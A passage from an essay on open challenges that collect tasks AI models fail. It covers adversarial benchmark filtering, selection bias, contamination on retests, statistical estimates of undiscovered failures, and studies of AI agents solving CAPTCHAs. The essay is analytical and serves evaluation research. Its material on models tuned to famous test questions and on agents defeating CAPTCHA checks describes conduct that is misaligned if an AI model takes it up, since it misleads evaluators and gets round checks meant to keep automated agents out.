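Luck, however, played very little part. In a rerun in May 2025, GPT-4o again scored 0% with one attempt at each question, and with five attempts at each it solved one of the 100. OpenAI's o1 scored 1% with one attempt at each. If many of the failures had been bad luck, the scores would have jumped as they did in the invented pool. The models of the time could do almost none of these tasks when run this way.

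A score of zero also hides differences between models, so the makers split the questions into 334 smaller ones, such as what one bottle costs without the discount. GPT-4o mini solved 26% of these at least once in five attempts and 9% in all five.

Later models did much better on the main questions. Kimi (2026), the model brand of the Chinese company Moonshot AI, published these scores in July 2026. Each score is the share of questions the model solved at least once in five attempts.

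| Model | Without code | With Python |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 23% | 46% |
| Kimi K3 | 23% | 41% |
| GPT-5.5 | 22% | 41% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 17% | 35% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 17% | 34% |

The fair baseline is GPT-4o's 1% on five attempts, because the zero at launch came from the runs used to shape the question set. A rise from 1% to about 20% is far too large to be luck, and letting the models write code roughly doubled the score. People who cited ZeroBench in early 2025 as something AI couldn't do were right about the models of the time, but the claim held for little more than a year.

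### The filter model's disadvantage

New runs don't correct for the choice of filter model, the model that must fail a task before organisers accept it. The collection will be hardest for that model, because the tasks reflect its particular weaknesses and miss many that other models have.

The effect can occur without luck. Suppose three models, A, B and C, each get 900 of 1,000 questions right, and no model's results change between runs. Any two models fail 40 of the same questions, including 20 that all three fail. The models are equally accurate on the full set, but their scores depend on which questions the organisers keep.

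| Questions kept | Number | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 1,000 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Those A fails | 100 | 0% | 60% | 60% |
| Those A or B fails | 160 | 38% | 38% | 63% |
| Those both A and B fail | 40 | 0% | 0% | 50% |

Using both A and B as filter models makes the comparison between them fair, but C still scores much higher than either because nobody selected tasks for its failures.

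Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, measured this with 18 language models and four existing tests, two of language inference and two of common sense. They filtered each test with AFLite, an automatic method that uses one model's internal representations of the questions to train many simple classifiers on random parts of the data. AFLite drops the questions that enough of these classifiers get right, and repeats the process until there are few left to drop. The researchers used each of the 18 models in turn to filter the tests, and each time scored all 18 on the questions that remained.

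Filtering with stronger models made the tests harder for all the models. On one of the inference tests, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering, but none scored above 45% after the strongest model had filtered it, and guessing would score about 33%. But the models' ranking depended on which model had filtered the test. No model rose in the ranking on a test it had filtered, and almost all fell, usually by several places.

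Some of the reshuffling is probably noise, because a few questions can change the order when every model scores between 35% and 45%. On the two common-sense tests, where scores stayed further apart, the stronger models still tended to rank higher. The filter model's fall is harder to attribute to noise, because chance would have moved some models up.

Phang and colleagues had less evidence about questions that people wrote to fool a model. In the second and third rounds of *Adversarial NLI*, where writers had tried to fool a RoBERTa model, RoBERTa scored well below chance, while most other models scored close to chance. The researchers drew no firm conclusion because only two of the 18 models had been targets in collections like this. Kiela and colleagues saw no dramatic differences between models on the same collection.

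Models in 2026 seem to have different weaknesses, so it matters which model organisers use to filter questions. On the ActiveVision pictures, Zhang and colleagues found only weak overlap between the questions that six leading models solved. GPT-5.5 solved nine of the 85 questions and Claude Fable 5 solved three. If organisers had kept only the 76 that GPT-5.5 failed, GPT-5.5 would have scored zero and Claude Fable 5 would probably have beaten it.

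Organisers can reduce the problem by using several filter models from different companies. For the fourth round of their language inference collection, Kiela and colleagues set writers against two models with different designs. Phang and colleagues agree that a varied group of filters should spread the disadvantage, but they point out that it costs more and does not solve another problem. The stronger the filter, the more it favoured questions on which human annotators disagreed, so the comparison between models depended on the most disputed answers.

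When organisers publish scores, they should also mark which models acted as filters and list the others separately. If a contest has enough entries, a better method is to assign each entrant one of several models at random. The organisers can then compare A with C using only the questions that people found by attacking B. In the invented example, A and C both solve 60 of the 100 questions that B fails, which correctly shows them to be equal. This works less well for two versions of one company's model, since the newer version may share some of the older one's weaknesses.

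### The dispute over scoring models on failures

Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, argued that researchers shouldn't build benchmarks from questions that models get wrong. They accepted that ordinary tests had become too easy and that high-scoring models still made obvious mistakes, but they thought that selecting questions this way was neither necessary nor sufficient for a good test.

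Their main objection is to the incentives such a benchmark creates. A new model can top it by making fewer errors than the filter model or just by making different ones, as C does in the table. Developers could even aim for different errors, for example by avoiding the data the filter model learned from, and then announce a breakthrough. The benchmark also leaves out skills the filter model has mastered, so a new model could lack them without scoring lower. Bowman and Dahl add that someone could build a test entirely from any imperfect model's errors, and that model's score of zero would not show how good it is.

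Kiela and colleagues, who built Dynabench, were more interested in a model's worst-case performance than its average. People will use models in critical settings, and a model that does well on typical questions may still fail on unusual ones. Ordinary benchmarks also stop being useful quickly. Models reached the top of GLUE, a popular collection of language tests, in about a year. Questions that fool a model cost more, about $1 each for *Adversarial NLI* against 50 to 64 cents for two ordinary collections, but they may stay useful for longer. Kiela and colleagues conceded that nobody can account for models that don't exist yet, and recommended testing on both adversarial and ordinary questions.

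Bowman and Dahl's preferred alternative is also expensive. They estimated that detecting an improvement from 98% to 98.1% takes about a hundred times as many questions as detecting one from 80% to 81%. Labelling 500,000 examples ten times each would cost over $1 million. Today's models are so accurate that a random sample consists almost entirely of questions they all get right.

Bowman and Dahl have the better argument about ranking models, and the results of Phang and colleagues support it. Bowman and Dahl's objection is much weaker against an open challenge that only aims to show that failures exist, because a counterexample is just as valid if the organisers found it by looking for it. Selection becomes a problem when the organisers add up their counterexamples and report a percentage.

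Bowman and Dahl also suggested a compromise that suits a contest well. Organisers can measure how hard it is to find valid failures in each of several models, and report an ordinary benchmark alongside. For example, entrants might need four hours per failure against one model and 20 minutes against another, under the same rules. Entrants attack every model, so the comparison doesn't favour one that was left out.

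### What people choose to submit

The tasks people submit are also a poor sample of the tasks people do. Entrants send in what occurs to them, often variations on an AI mistake they have seen online, such as miscounting the letters in a word. They also send in whatever earns money fastest, as the workers in *Beat the Machine* did. Few people submit dull, routine work tasks, such as checking whether two invoices match.

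In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) ran a controlled experiment that shows how rewarding model failures changes the mix of questions people write. They randomly divided crowdworkers into three groups, gave them all the same pool of short Wikipedia passages and asked for five questions about each passage. Two groups tried to fool a model (BERT for one, ELECTRA for the other) and earned 15 cents for each success on top of 75 cents for the five questions. The third group just wrote questions. The study involved 741 question writers, took seven months and cost about $50,000.

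For BERT, the researchers compared three sets of questions on the same passages, with 1,130 questions in each. The first set contained questions that fooled BERT, the second was a random sample of all the questions written by the group trying to fool it, and the third came from the group with no model to fool.

| First word of the question | Fooled BERT | Written to fool BERT | Written without a model |
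|---|---|---|---|
| What | 587 | 492 | 416 |
| Who | 159 | 182 | 220 |
| When | 50 | 103 | 148 |

Questions about dates became rarer in two steps. People trying to fool BERT wrote fewer of them, probably because they noticed the model was good at dates. Keeping only the questions that fooled it then halved the number again. A challenge that publishes only the model's confirmed failures goes through both steps, and readers see only the questions that remain. A few workers also ignored an instruction not to ask about the passage itself. One asked for the number one digit less than the largest number in the text, a question hardly anybody would ask outside a contest.

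Kaushik and colleagues then trained models on each kind of question and tested them on other collections. The table gives the percentage of questions that a RoBERTa model answered exactly right after training on each set.

| Test | Trained on questions that fooled BERT | Trained on questions written to fool BERT | Trained on ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written to fool RoBERTa | 21.9 | 21.3 | 12.8 |
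| Written to fool BERT | 30.2 | 31.3 | 20.0 |
| DROP (also written to fool a model) | 34.1 | 38.1 | 24.4 |
| SQuAD (Wikipedia) | 60.0 | 65.4 | 66.4 |
| NewsQA (news articles) | 33.8 | 39.5 | 44.0 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 37.0 | 43.3 | 47.0 |

Training on adversarial questions improved results on adversarial tests but lowered them on most others. When the researchers trained BERT instead, ordinary questions gave significantly better results than adversarial ones on nine of 12 outside collections, by more than ten points on six. Questions written to fool a model evidently resemble each other more than they resemble ordinary questions, even when different people wrote them about different passages. Models trained only on the questions that succeeded in fooling a model did worse on most of the tests than models trained on a random selection of the same workers' questions.

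Although the experiment studied training rather than testing and used old models, it gives a good reason to doubt that a score on submitted failures predicts performance on anything else. A company that tries to fix its model by training it only on a contest's winning entries might make it worse at ordinary work. Adding those entries to a large body of ordinary data is less risky. In the same study, models trained on both kinds of data closed some of the gap.

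The mix of submissions matters even to someone who only wants to know where a model goes wrong. Suppose an office asks a model 10,000 questions, 500 of which involve pictures. If the model gets 10% of the picture questions and 1% of the written ones wrong, it makes 50 errors about pictures and 95 about text. Entrants in a challenge know that pictures are a weak point, so they submit 80 picture failures and 20 written ones. A manager who read that list might ban picture questions, expecting to remove most of the office's errors, but the ban would remove only about a third.

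It doesn't help to give the submissions different weights, because the model failed every one of them. To estimate an error rate, organisers need questions that nobody chose for their difficulty. They can use the submissions to decide which kinds of question to measure, draw a fresh sample of each kind, and calculate

overall error rate = Σ wₖeₖ,

where wₖ is the share of real use that belongs to kind k and eₖ is the error rate on the fresh sample. For the office, that is 0.05 × 10% + 0.95 × 1%, or 1.45%.

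Organisers can also widen the range of submissions by giving entrants real text to edit. For a Dynabench project on judging whether a text is positive or negative, researchers asked some writers to edit a sentence from a real product or service review until it fooled the model. The results were more varied than the sentences other writers made up from scratch. Kaushik and colleagues suggest the same approach for questions. An open challenge could give each entrant a randomly chosen question from a library's enquiry desk and ask for a version that the model gets wrong.

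### Retesting after publication

A new model's success on a task that organisers published last year as an AI failure may not reflect progress in AI, though people usually assume it does. The company may have trained the model on the question and its answer, perhaps by accident, since the question is now online. It may have fixed only a narrow weakness, for example by training on thousands of coloured signs after a mistake on one caused embarrassment. Or the original failure may have been bad luck, so there was nothing to fix.

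Organisers can tell these explanations apart if they prepare before they publish. They should keep a few variants of each released question private, with the same logic but different answers, so that a memorised answer doesn't help. A variant of the OPEN ALL NIGHT question might show MIND THE STEP in blue, red and green, for which the answer is green, blue and blue. They also need fresh questions of related kinds, such as which letters of a sign stay lit if every fourth bulb has failed. The invented scores in this table show the pattern each explanation would produce.

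| | Published questions | Private variants | Fresh questions of related kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model, on new runs | 30% | 45% | 60% |
| New model that saw the published answers | 95% | 45% | 60% |
| New model with a narrow repair | 90% | 88% | 60% |
| New model that is better in general | 85% | 90% | 93% |

The old model has to retake the whole test because its scores are the baseline. It does better on the variants than on the published questions, even though the logic is the same, because the organisers selected only the published questions for its failures. If they had assumed it would score 0% on everything, the new model that had only seen the published answers would appear to have gained 45 points on the variants. People should also try the variants, in case a change of wording has made one harder for everybody.

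Comparing scores on published and private questions is informative only if the two sets are equally hard. GPT-5.6 Sol did better on the public ARC-AGI-3 games than on the semi-private ones, but those are harder for people too, so the gap doesn't show whether the model had seen the public games. When Kelly and colleagues released about a fifth of Humanity's First Exam, they avoided this problem by choosing questions that represented the categories in the whole exam. If later models do much better on the public part than on the private part, and models from before the release didn't, the most likely reason is that the later models learned from the published questions.

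However, the public part has only 112 questions, or 28 families if DeepMind released whole families. A model that solved 86% of the private families would have to solve nearly all of the public ones before the difference was clearly more than luck. Organisers who want to detect a smaller effect should publish more questions and write more private ones to match. They should also replace the private ones from time to time, because a question sent to a company's servers is no longer completely secret.

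Famous questions are the least useful for retesting, because companies may have tuned their models for them. Since 2024 the developer Simon Willison has asked new models to write code that draws a pelican riding a bicycle, and the test is now a ritual at model releases. Huxiu's *1350张图后 GPT-6 Astra险胜* (2026) reports that people have seriously investigated whether companies tune for the pelican. Its testers turned the idea into a game in which models drew 150 words and phrases and other models guessed what each drawing showed. Scores for ordinary words ranged from 70 to 87, but the highest score for scenes that reverse what people expect was 34. Most guesses for one such scene, a mouse chasing a cat, were wrong.

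No people guessed, so some of the drawings may have been unrecognisable to anyone. But swapping the roles in a familiar scene is an easy way to write a variant, and it can reveal when a model answers the well-known question instead of the one it was asked.

A retest should include the questions that models failed in every earlier contest, even those that models solved long ago. Kiela and colleagues warned that progress can go in circles if each year's searchers concentrate on the latest weakness, because a newer model may lose a skill that nobody tests any more. They compared dropping old questions to throwing away old software tests after writing new ones, and suggested counting every round but giving recent ones more weight.

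## Estimate what the search did not find

People who cite the list of failures from a finished search usually want to know how many more there are. Four methods can give a rough estimate from the organiser's records. Ecologists use some of them to estimate how many species live in a partly surveyed forest, and software testers have borrowed them to estimate how many bugs remain. Each method relies on an assumption that entrants in an open challenge are likely to break, so organisers also need to know whether the estimate is probably too high or too low.

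### When nobody finds a failure

Suppose a model answers 3,000 randomly chosen everyday questions and gets them all right. If its true error rate is *p*, the chance of such a run is (1 − p)^3000. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.1%, so a model with a higher error rate would seldom do this well. In general, after n random trials without a failure, we can say with 95% confidence that

error rate < 3 / n.

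Statisticians call this the rule of three. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost −3. The rule gives only an upper limit, and even a low limit can allow many mistakes. A model that answers a million questions a day with an error rate of 0.1% gets 1,000 of them wrong.

The assumption that the trials are random is the most likely to fail. In a public search, 3,000 attempts might be 300 questions asked ten times each. If the model nearly always gives the same answer to the same question, those attempts amount to about 300 trials, and the limit is 1% instead of 0.1%. The limit also doesn't cover topics that no entrant asks about, such as bus timetables, however large n is.

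If entrants find no failures on the topics they do try, the error rate in ordinary use is probably even lower than 3/n, because people who want a model to fail ask harder questions than ordinary users. Organisers can avoid both problems by applying the rule to a random sample of real questions and using the public search to look for failures too rare to appear in the sample.

### Kinds of failure that turn up only once

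If the search finds failures, the rare ones help estimate how many kinds it missed. Suppose judges accept 400 valid submissions and sort them into 60 kinds, such as misreading coloured letters. Of these, 24 kinds appear once, 12 appear twice, and the other 24 account for the remaining 352 submissions. If the entrants had found nearly everything, most kinds would have appeared several times. The entrants could easily have missed the 24 kinds that appeared once, so there are probably others just as rare that nobody found.

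The Good-Turing estimator, named after the wartime codebreakers I. J. Good and Alan Turing, gives the chance that the next valid submission will be of a new kind. If f₁ is the number of kinds seen once and n is the number of submissions, that chance is about

f₁ / n = 24 / 400 = 6%.

The statistician Anne Chao's formula estimates how many kinds remain unseen. With f₂ as the number of kinds seen twice, there are at least about

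f₁² / (2f₂) = 24² / 24 = 24.

That makes at least 84 kinds in all. This is a minimum because some kinds may be too rare to affect the counts.

Both formulas assume that each submission is an independent draw from the same pool of failures, and copying breaks this assumption. Suppose 12 of the 24 kinds of failure seen once appear on a forum, and two more people submit a version of each. Those 12 kinds now have three submissions each, which leaves 12 kinds seen once. The estimate of unseen kinds falls from 24 to 6, although the copied submissions involved no new searching.

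Mistaken failures have the opposite effect, because a wrong answer key often produces a kind of failure that is seen only once. If eight of the 24 one-off failures were due to wrong keys, the estimate should have been about 11 unseen kinds. The estimate also depends on how finely the judges divide the failures. If they treated every colour of letter as a separate kind, many more kinds would be seen only once. They should therefore fix the categories before counting, and have two people sort the submissions separately.

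### Software testing as the discovery of species

*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied these methods to fuzzing, in which a tool generates inputs for a program and checks whether any of them makes it misbehave. Testers had no sound way to estimate the risk that remained after a week of fuzzing without a crash. Böhme noticed that ecologists face the same problem. They estimate that Earth has 8.7 million species but have discovered only 14% of them. *STADS* treats each input like an animal caught in a survey. The input's species is what it makes the program do, such as the path the program takes through its code.

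*Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) treats the Good-Turing estimate as an upper limit on the chance that the next input exposes an error, even when testers have found none. A tester can count a crash as a species of its own, so a crash not yet seen is one of the undiscovered species. The next input can't be more likely to trigger that crash than to reveal any new species. If a million inputs have produced no crash and 50 kinds of behaviour that appeared only once, the limit is 0.005%.

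This limit is harder to apply to a language model, because a model that answers one question correctly can still fail on another of the same kind. For example, it can read nine signs correctly and misread the tenth. In an open challenge, it makes more sense to treat kinds of failure as the species, so the method only works if the challenge has found some failures.

Fuzzers also violate the assumption that draws are independent. AFL, the fuzzer Böhme tested, bases later inputs on the results of earlier ones, much as people build on a question that nearly fooled a model. Böhme ran it on six open-source programs for a total of 8.2 months and found that the estimates were still reasonably accurate and improved as the number of inputs grew.

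That is encouraging, but people's searches depend on each other in ways that a fuzzer's don't. People read the same forums and move to whatever topic is fashionable. Ozment studied security flaws people had found in the operating system OpenBSD and decided not to fit a discovery model because the discoveries weren't independent.

### Why each new kind costs more

Testers can also estimate what further searching would find. If *u* is the estimated number of unseen kinds, m more submissions should reveal about

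u(1 − e^(−mf₁ / (nu)))

of them. The table applies this to the contest with 400 submissions.

| Valid submissions | New kinds of failure | Submissions per new kind |
|---|---|---|
| First 400 | 60 | 7 |
| Next 400 | 15 | 26 |
| Next 400 | 6 | about 70 |
| Next 400 | 2 | about 200 |

If each valid submission takes about four hours of searching, as in the invented log, finding a new kind takes under 30 hours in the first batch and around 800 in the last. The later rows probably undercount new kinds, because 24 is a minimum, but the time per new kind would still rise. Searchers find the common kinds early, and after that most of their successes repeat kinds already found.

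Experience with software fits this pattern. Eric Rescorla's *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea* cites Brady and colleagues' argument that testing a large system soon brings diminishing returns once the most obvious bugs are gone. Ozment found evidence that the rate of bug discovery in OpenBSD was falling.

However, a falling rate may show only that one way of searching has stopped finding much. In May 2026, Anthropic's Mythos model searched the code of curl, a heavily checked data-transfer program whose bug bounty had ended in January. According to Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026), it found one low-severity bug, along with several false positives and an issue that the project considered insignificant. Yet in October, curl's lead developer was still describing large volumes of high-quality reports at a technical meeting (Stenberg,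 *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, 2026). Some of them concerned ordinary bugs rather than security flaws, but one strong model had evidently not come close to finding everything.

### Comparing two groups of searchers

Organisers can also compare what two groups find. Ecologists call this capture-recapture, because they catch some fish, mark them, put them back and see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. If the first group of searchers finds n₁ kinds of failure, the second finds n₂, and m kinds are on both lists, the estimated total is

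n₁n₂ / m.

Suppose the groups find 40 and 30 kinds, with 12 in common. The second group found 12 of the first group's 40, or 30%. If it also found 30% of the kinds the first group missed, its 30 kinds are 30% of the total, so there are about 100. Together the groups found 58, so about 42 remain unfound. With only 12 kinds in common, chance alone could put the true total anywhere from about 65 to 130.

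The weak assumption is that the second group is no more likely to find a kind of failure the first group found than any other kind. Usually it is more likely to, because some kinds are easy for everyone to find. Suppose there are 200 kinds, and each group finds 90% of the 20 easy ones and 10% of the 180 hard ones. Each group finds 36 kinds, with about 18 in common, so the formula gives 72. This estimate is almost two thirds too low because the overlap consists mainly of easy kinds.

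Groups that specialise cause the opposite error, an estimate that is too high. If one group tests mostly pictures and the other mostly arithmetic, their findings will overlap little even if each has nearly exhausted its own subject. Organisers should ask both groups to cover the same range of tasks, but recruit them separately and not show either group the other's findings until the end.

An organiser's own staff can serve as one of the groups. If the staff keep a secret list of 25 kinds of failure and the public finds 10 of them, the public has probably found about 40% of all the kinds that exist. The true share may be lower if both groups found mostly easy ones.

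### How often people find the same flaw

Security researchers have measured this overlap because it affects whether governments should keep software flaws secret. A spy agency that knows of a flaw can use it to break into computers, but everyone who uses the software is at risk if a criminal finds the same flaw.

*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) examined 2,679 records of flaws, nearly all of them serious, in Chrome, Firefox, the Android operating system and the encryption software OpenSSL. At least two parties had independently reported 340 of them, or 12.7%. The rate was 10.8% for Chrome, 14.0% for Firefox, 21.9% for Android and 3.5% for OpenSSL. The OpenSSL rate is based on only two duplicates among 57 flaws, and the project's records are incomplete. For example, two teams found its best-known flaw, Heartbleed, within days of each other, but the project credited only one.

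*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a report for the research organisation RAND, gives a much lower figure. It is based on more than 200 exploits, programs that take advantage of secret flaws, from a private group's collection covering 14 years. In a typical year, outsiders found and disclosed 5.76% of the flaws that were still secret. Over 90 days the figure was 0.87%, and over the whole 14 years it was 40%.

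The length of time each study covered explains little of the gap between them. Within three months of the first report, someone else had reported 9.5% of the Chrome flaws and 20.2% of the Android ones, compared with less than 1% in the RAND data. Who was searching probably matters more. Herr and colleagues counted a match whenever two parties reported the same flaw to the software's maker, and many of those parties were looking for similar things. Ablon and Bogart compared a private group that wanted usable exploits with people who published what they found. They suggest that the two sides looked for different flaws and used different techniques, since fuzzing often finds different flaws than reading code does.

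Neither figure is exact. Herr and colleagues could count a second discovery only if someone reported it before the fix became public, so they probably missed many. But some of the discoveries they counted may not have been independent. When well-known researchers find a flaw in Microsoft's malware scanner, for instance, others learn that it is a good place to look. The first version of *Taking Stock* also counted duplicates that Google's own testing system had generated. Removing these and other errors lowered the rates for Chrome and Firefox by about three percentage points.

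Ablon and Bogart point out that a small overlap could mean that flaws are plentiful or that they are very hard to find. Under capture-recapture, an overlap of 5.76% would suggest that the public finds about one in 17 of the existing flaws each year. That estimate is probably too low, because the private group wasn't looking for the same flaws.

In the Chrome records, about 1,600 of the 1,798 flaws had one reporter and roughly 155 had exactly two. From these counts, Chao's formula gives more than 8,000 unseen flaws, which is almost certainly far too high. Once Google fixed a flaw, searchers had little reason to report it again, so many flaws with one reporter would otherwise have had several. A contest that pays only for the first example of each kind of failure, and publishes it at once, would overestimate what it missed for the same reason. Organisers can still pay little or nothing for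 repeats, but they should record them and keep accepted failures secret until the contest closes.

### When the searchers are AI models

AI models can also differ widely in what they find. *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws* (Mitchell, 2026) reports a test in which the security company Echo had three models search the same three software projects. Checks reduced the models' 446 findings to 121 distinct potential flaws. Of these, 100 were found by only one model, 20 by two models, and one by all three.

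Chao's formula, adjusted for only three searchers, gives two thirds of 100² / (2 × 20), or about 167 further flaws. That may be too high, because the models could be good at finding different kinds of flaw and some of the 100 might not be real problems. In one case, a model rated an issue critical and another classed it as documented behaviour, but testing later showed that it was minor. SRLabs' *Beyond Fable*, a smaller comparison, found that only two of 53 categories of flaw appeared in all four models' results. But SRLabs hadn't validated the findings, and one model had searched only one of the two programs, so the real overlap could be larger.

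Overlap between people's findings is weaker evidence that little remains if they all used the same model. Stenberg lists duplicates among the problems with AI reports, because more than one person runs the same tools. If two groups in an open challenge rely on the same chatbot for ideas, capture-recapture may underestimate what remains because both groups have missed the same things.

### The reward as a price

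In 2002 the computer scientist Stuart Schechter proposed measuring security by the price of a flaw. If a company offers a reward and nobody claims it, finding a flaw probably costs informed searchers more than the reward. Ozment also considered an economic approach, in case engineering measures of security proved inadequate.

Suppose the reward is R, and a searcher who finds a failure has a chance *q* of collecting it, allowing for rivals and strict judges. Searching is worthwhile if the expected cost of finding a failure is less than qR, so an unclaimed reward suggests that

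cost of finding a failure > qR.

If a searcher's time is worth $50 an hour and the finder is sure to collect a $1,000 reward, finding a failure must take more than 20 hours. If the finder has only a 50% chance of collecting, it must take more than ten hours.

This method works only if capable people knew about the reward and considered looking. Schneier saw the same weakness in unclaimed prizes. If nobody looked, the method makes failures seem more expensive to find than they are. It also ignores the many people who look for AI mistakes for fun and will claim a reward even if it doesn't cover their time.

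Errors can remain even when nobody claims a reward for finding them. In 2007 the physicist Garrett Lisi offered $100 to anyone who could find sign errors, such as a plus that should be a minus, in his online physics notes. According to his account in FQxI's *I Paid the Clanker*, there were "no takers", and he forgot about the contest. In September 2026 an AI agent acting for a man named Arkadiy emailed him a list of six sign errors in the notes, and Lisi paid the $100.

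Nobody had claimed the reward before, but Lisi's account doesn't record how many people looked for errors, and perhaps nobody did. The offer may have gone unnoticed, so the unclaimed reward doesn't show that finding a sign error cost more than $100. The agent's success also doesn't show that people in 2007 missed anything, because the original notes may have contained no sign errors. The collection has grown from about 50 notes to more than 500, and Lisi joked about disqualifying the agent because the errors had entered the notes many years after the contest began.

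Finding errors has also become cheaper. Lisi says that anyone can now find mistakes in almost any large mathematical work by giving a leading AI model a one-sentence prompt. *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* (Valsorda, 2026) similarly argues that AI models are as good as almost any security researcher, so the hard part is now deciding which possible flaws are real. Echo's three searches cost about $355, or about $3 for each of the 121 potential flaws, not counting the work of checking them. A reward that went unclaimed in 2007 is therefore poor evidence of what a search would cost today. Organisers who cite an unclaimed reward should give the dates and treat the release of a stronger search tool as the start of a new test.

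### Which way the errors run

Public searches violate several assumptions of these methods. The table shows how each violation usually affects the estimated number of failures not yet found.

| What happens | Estimate of what remains | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Entrants copy each other | Too low | Rare failures appear common, and two groups' lists match |
| Entrants reuse a trick that works | Too low | Submissions pile up in a few kinds |
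| Everyone has the same blind spot | Too low | The missing kinds leave no trace in any count |
| Entrants get bored and stop | Too low | Organisers mistake the silence for a lack of failures |
| Entrants avoid kinds that someone has already submitted | Too high | Kinds that would have recurred appear only once |
| Two groups specialise in different topics | Too high | Their lists have little in common |
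| Judges accept mistaken failures | Too high | Each mistake tends to look like a new kind |

Organisers can partly control the last three rows through the payment rules, the instructions to each group and the checks on answers. The first four are harder to prevent, and shared blind spots may be impossible to detect from the search results alone. So if the organisers have done their checks well, an estimate that many failures remain is more trustworthy than an estimate that few remain.

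A search can also look finished because entrants have become bored. Suppose the contest with 400 submissions gets only five in its last month, all of kinds already seen. If the chance of a new kind is still 6% per submission, five submissions would all be repeats 73% of the time, so this result is weak evidence that the search is finished. Organisers should judge that by the share of recent submissions that are of a new kind, and only when there are enough submissions to tell.

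### What CAPTCHAs still keep machines out

CAPTCHA makers have spent more than two decades on a similar search, and they have a commercial reason to succeed. If tasks that people pass and machines fail were easy to find, CAPTCHAs should already use them.

*HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, June 2026) tested how well eight AI agents could solve ten families of CAPTCHA by looking at a web page, clicking and dragging. The agents did much worse as conditions became harder.

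| Test | Best agent | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ten ordinary families on a clean page | Claude Opus 4.6 | 90% |
| The same families on a cluttered page | Claude Opus 4.6 | 79% |
| Harder versions of five families | Claude Opus 4.6 | 62% |
| Eight families, with the solving process also checked | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45% |

Distorted text, the original CAPTCHA, no longer stops the leading models. Four of the eight agents read it correctly every time. On clean pages, at least one agent succeeded more than 96% of the time in eight of the ten families. The exceptions were rearranging a board and clicking a series of icons in the right order, where the highest success rates were 88% and 55.5%, respectively.

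Checking the process made the largest difference. When the agent also had to leave a record of clicks and drags that matched the intended way of solving the puzzle, Claude Opus 4.6's score on the same eight families fell from 88% to 24%. Some of those failures may reflect clumsy control of the page, but a correct answer could also fail because the mouse movement looked wrong. A website has good reason to reject a visitor who moves like a machine, but an open challenge should accept the correct answer because the agent has solved the task.

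Even the low scores aren't yet counterexamples. Song and colleagues report no human pass rate alongside them, and people might also do badly on the harder versions. All eight agents also ran on models that newer ones have since outperformed.

Reports about newer models conflict. *Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?* (Schneier, September 2026) quotes an account of an Anthropic document in which a powerful Claude model, trying to pick out the shape that didn't match the others, went over the same pictures for so long that the test expired. Schneier had also seen unofficial reports that GPT-6 Astra had solved all 48 levels of *I'm Not a Robot*, a game made of increasingly absurd CAPTCHAs, and wrote that it was hard to know what to believe. Both could be true, since they concern different models and puzzles, but neither gives a success rate over repeated attempts. The game isn't easy for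 people, and one reader commented that he couldn't get past the fourth level, which asks for squares containing a vegetable.

By late 2026, there was evidence that AI had trouble with ordered clicks, some comparisons of shapes and the harder puzzles, but no published test had compared the newest models with people on the same CAPTCHAs. CAPTCHA makers have found few such tasks after a long search, but they search only a narrow range. Their tasks must take nearly everyone only a few seconds, fit on a web page, and come from a program that can produce and mark an unlimited number of them. They can't use a task that takes an hour or needs a person to judge the answer, however badly AI does on it. Estimates based on CAPTCHAs will therefore understate how much people can do that AI cannot.

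The continued use of a CAPTCHA is also weak evidence that machines fail it. A puzzle that an advanced agent solves nine times out of ten may still be worth keeping if it stops simpler programs and makes each fake account more expensive to create.
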